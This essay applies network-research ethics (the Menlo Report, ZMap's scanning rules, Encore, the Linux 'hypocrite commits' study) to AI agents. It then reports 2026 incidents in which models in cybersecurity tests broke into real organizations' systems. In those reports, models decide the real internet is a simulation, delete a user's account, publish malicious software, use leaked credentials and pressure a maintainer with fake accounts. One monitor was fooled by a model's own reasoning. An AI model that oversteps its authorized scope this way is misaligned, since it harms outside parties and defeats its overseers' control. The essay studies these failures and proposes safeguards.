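Network researchers faced these problems long before AI agents did. The Common Rule often doesn't apply to their work because they study machines, but their work can still harm the people who depend on those machines. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. The Menlo Report asks researchers to consider people who aren't the targets of a study but may be affected by it. It adds a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which requires researchers to check the law,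 be open about their methods and take responsibility for their actions.

The next year, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could contact nearly every public address on the internet, about 3.7 billion of them, from one computer in under 45 minutes. They recommended some rules for using it:

- Warn the local network's administrators, and make sure that the scan won't overload anything.
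- Put a web page at the scanning computer's address that explains who is scanning and why.
- Give owners a simple way to opt out, and honor it promptly.
- Scan no more widely or often than the research needs, and spread the traffic out.
- Never exploit a weakness or open anything protected.

After about 200 scans, the researchers had excluded roughly 0.1% of addresses at their owners' request. Fifteen people had replied with threats of retaliation, and in two cases someone retaliated by flooding the university's network with traffic.

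An opt-out is weaker than consent because the owner can object only after the first scan arrives. Researchers accept this because each computer gets only a packet or so of data, while the results can show how many computers have a dangerous flaw. That seems reasonable, but only as long as the scanner doesn't enter any of the computers, since entering even one requires much more permission than scanning many from outside.

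The company could adopt most of these rules. Its agent could identify itself, limit how often it contacts any one site, and leave a working address for complaints. But an agent that doesn't remember earlier conversations will probe the same clinic again tomorrow, so the company has to keep the list of owners who have opted out and enforce it for every copy of the agent.

An agent doesn't have permission to probe a system just because the owner hasn't prohibited it. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Under the 2022 internet standard for these files, they don't authorize access to anything. American and British laws on computer misuse depend on whether access was authorized, so someone can break them without meaning any harm. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith,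 but that policy wouldn't obviously cover an agent trying to deliver a file.

### Two studies that review boards waved through

In 2015 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented Encore, a system for measuring internet censorship. Website owners added a short piece of code to their pages. When someone visited, the code made her browser try to load something from a site that her government might block, and reported whether it loaded. The researchers collected measurements from 170 countries. Most visitors didn't know this was happening, and their internet records would show that they had tried to reach a banned site.

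The ethics boards at the two researchers' universities decided that Encore wasn't research on human subjects. The conference's reviewers disagreed about the ethics, and the conference published the paper with a statement at the top declining to endorse its methods. Burnett and Feamster had a serious defense. Ordinary web pages already make browsers contact other sites without asking users, and the researchers had restricted later tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers contact all the time. They also argued that asking for consent could put people in more danger, since somebody who has agreed to test censorship can no longer deny it. But that argument also suggests that the tests were already exposing people to danger without their knowledge.

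The other dispute was over Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether volunteers would notice a plausible fix that secretly introduced a flaw. They sent several of these fixes, which they called "hypocrite commits", under false names, and intended to point out each flaw before anyone added it to the software. Their university's board also decided that this wasn't human research, although the experiment tested whether particular people would make a mistake.

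When the volunteers found out in 2021, a senior Linux developer banned the whole university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Linux developers then re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university. Nearly all were made in good faith, and most were correct. The flawed submissions may never have reached any users, but losing trust in the university made far more work for the volunteers than reading a few bad patches did.

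When companies hire security testers, they avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand on which systems the testers may attack and when. Some staff may not know about the test, but someone authorized to speak for the company does. The Minnesota researchers could have asked the Linux project's leaders for the same arrangement.

### The agents that reached the real internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

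In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions didn't limit where it could look.

One of the models, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost contact with its target when the test system automatically shut the target down. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It found evidence both ways and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned about 9,000 targets, some of which it took for other contestants' machines, and broke into one company's systems. Much later it recognized the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

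The scan was tiny by the standards of network research. ZMap's creators contacted hundreds of thousands of times as many addresses and upset very few people. Unlike them, the model didn't identify itself, gave nobody a way to object, and entered when it found a way in.

Anthropic published a reassessment in September. Its researchers showed each piece of evidence from the model's tests to a fresh copy of the same model, which judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% during the incident. When the researchers replayed the tests, the model decided it was in a simulation 75% of the time. The model also stopped partly by luck. When they replayed the run from the moment it recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it the same independent chance, it would need more than 120 actions for a 50% chance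 of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

### Real, but was it allowed?

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its assigned target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognized that the website and its users were real but attacked the site anyway, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

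Anthropic's researchers paused one of these runs at various points and asked the model questions. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization. But when they asked who had given that authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always answered that it had none. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. When they asked it to put probabilities on what the target was, it gave an average probability of 25% that it was attacking a real company with no connection to the exercise.

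The researchers then replayed the run with different clues added. These are the shares of replays in which the model continued to engage with the real company:

| Clue added | Only read pages or data | Scanned, changed things or tried to get past protections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
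| A note from the people running the test forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the target was real made no difference, presumably because the model already believed it. Evidence about permission made a large one.

Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was harder to stop. It published harmful software in a public library, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then used one security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. Early on, it had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it decided that it was in a simulation. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when given stronger evidence. But it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Only telling it unambiguously that it was dealing with the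 public internet always stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

When the agent had just read a reminder of which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. The run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a sentence at the top of the instructions had a lot of time to lose its effect.

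### Changing the diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had false information about their environment and, on this view, had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements.

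The new diagnosis fits the evidence better, although the setup still deserves much of the blame. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command for giving up didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system.

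A false statement about internet access can't explain every such incident, because a similar one happened without any false statement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a cybersecurity test. It ran the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and AISI was not sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

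The worst of these actions resembled the Linux experiment. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. But the Minnesota researchers at least planned to reveal the flaws, and the volunteers knew who was responsible.

Outside scrutiny is still incomplete. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, but METR doesn't seem to have published its findings yet. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the Hugging Face incident, two of its staff and a researcher from another organization spent six days at OpenAI. METR also reports that a first scan of its own tests found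 no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they had only the report to work from.

### Settling permission first

Agents need more than careful tests of whether a target is real. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 negligent for never running such tests. However, the research model tested at length and still got the wrong answer, and Opus 4.7 attacked even though it had the right one.

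An agent usually tests whether a system is real by sending it something and seeing what comes back, so by the time it learns that the system is real, it has already contacted it. A single request for a public page does almost no harm, but a stronger test can cause the harm the agent was trying to avoid. For example, if the agent tries a password to see whether an account is genuine, and it is, the agent has already broken in.

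Permission is different because the agent can usually check for it without touching the target. It can reread its instructions or ask the person who gave them. In the table above, even the notice on the company's own system could not prevent all contact, because the model had to reach the system to see it. The note from the people running the test prevented all further contact, and they could have included it in the original instructions.

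An instruction also works whether or not the agent understands its surroundings. "Do not access the internet" applies even if the agent finds that it has access. If the agent was instead told "You do not have internet access" and discovers that this is false, it has to work out what else is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions and to list which targets and actions are allowed. Testers should also confirm that the task can be done, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere.

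The web would be useless if every program needed written permission to load a page, and nobody asks before reading a newspaper's website. Someone who makes a web page public invites people to read it, and an agent can reasonably rely on the same invitation if it reads at about the rate a person would. The invitation doesn't extend to guessing passwords or a clinic's unlisted web addresses.

Uninvited testing sometimes helps the target. Two of the organizations in Anthropic's report had weaknesses that they didn't know about, and a criminal might have found them next. Many companies therefore publish rules inviting outsiders to look for flaws in certain systems, and often pay for what they find. An agent can work within those rules. Where a company hasn't published any, an agent that happens to notice a flaw can report it without using it to get in. This will leave some flaws undiscovered,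 but otherwise every agent would decide for itself which organizations would welcome a break-in.

The person giving permission must also be entitled to give it. The customer can authorize the sleep-watch company to send her records, but she can't authorize it to search her clinic's network. Opus 4.7 withdrew its claim that it was authorized as soon as somebody asked who had authorized it, so an agent should have to answer that question before it contacts a new system. For anything beyond ordinary reading, it should be able to state who owns the system, who gave permission and what the permission covers.

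The company shouldn't rely on the agent to check whether it is allowed to probe a system. Separate software can hold a list of approved systems and block connections to any others. If a second model monitors for violations, it should probably assess the agent's actions without reading its explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

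### What the developers' documents ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how their models should behave. Both covered scope and side effects before the incidents.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which the company has since revised, says that a model doing a long task should agree with the people it works for on which smaller goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money, sending messages or sharing data), and when it has to stop and ask. The model should then stay within those limits unless somebody with the authority to change them does so.

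Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It tells Claude to work within what people have asked and authorized it to do. Because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask while continuing with other work, or make reversible choices. The constitution says the best time to pause is just before a potentially destructive action. It also warns against the mistake that Mythos 5 later made. When Claude meets an obstacle, it should be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply, and should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real.

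An agent that pauses only before destructive actions may never pause before a scan, because a scan doesn't look destructive. A contract can help by listing the systems the agent may contact, so that it doesn't have to judge how harmful each contact would be. But people can't foresee every system an agent will come across, and badly written instructions may not say which systems are in scope at all, as in Anthropic's tests. The agent then needs the kind of judgment described in the constitution to recognize that it doesn't have permission to probe a system just because no one ruled it out.

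In both documents, the developer, the business using the model and the user set the scope, but the owner of the clinic's server does not. Under both documents, models should avoid harming outsiders, but an outsider can't refuse a probe she doesn't know about, so the agent has to assume it lacks her permission until it has some reason to think otherwise.

A written rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Anthropic later built a simulated version of its tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer. The newer models did much better, but a model that breaks into a stranger's system in even a small fraction of tasks it can't solve within the permitted scope needs more than a rule to restrain it. The simulation may exaggerate the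 problem, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

Giving agents a good way to stop may help as much as better rules. Anthropic's researchers replayed the research model's run, but this time let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, as long as it explained why. The model gave up within four turns every time when the replay started at the point where its target disappeared, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when the replay started at the point where it was already debating whether the internet was real. The support agent should also be able to tell the customer that it couldn't find the right address and that she should phone the clinic, and the company should count that as a good result.
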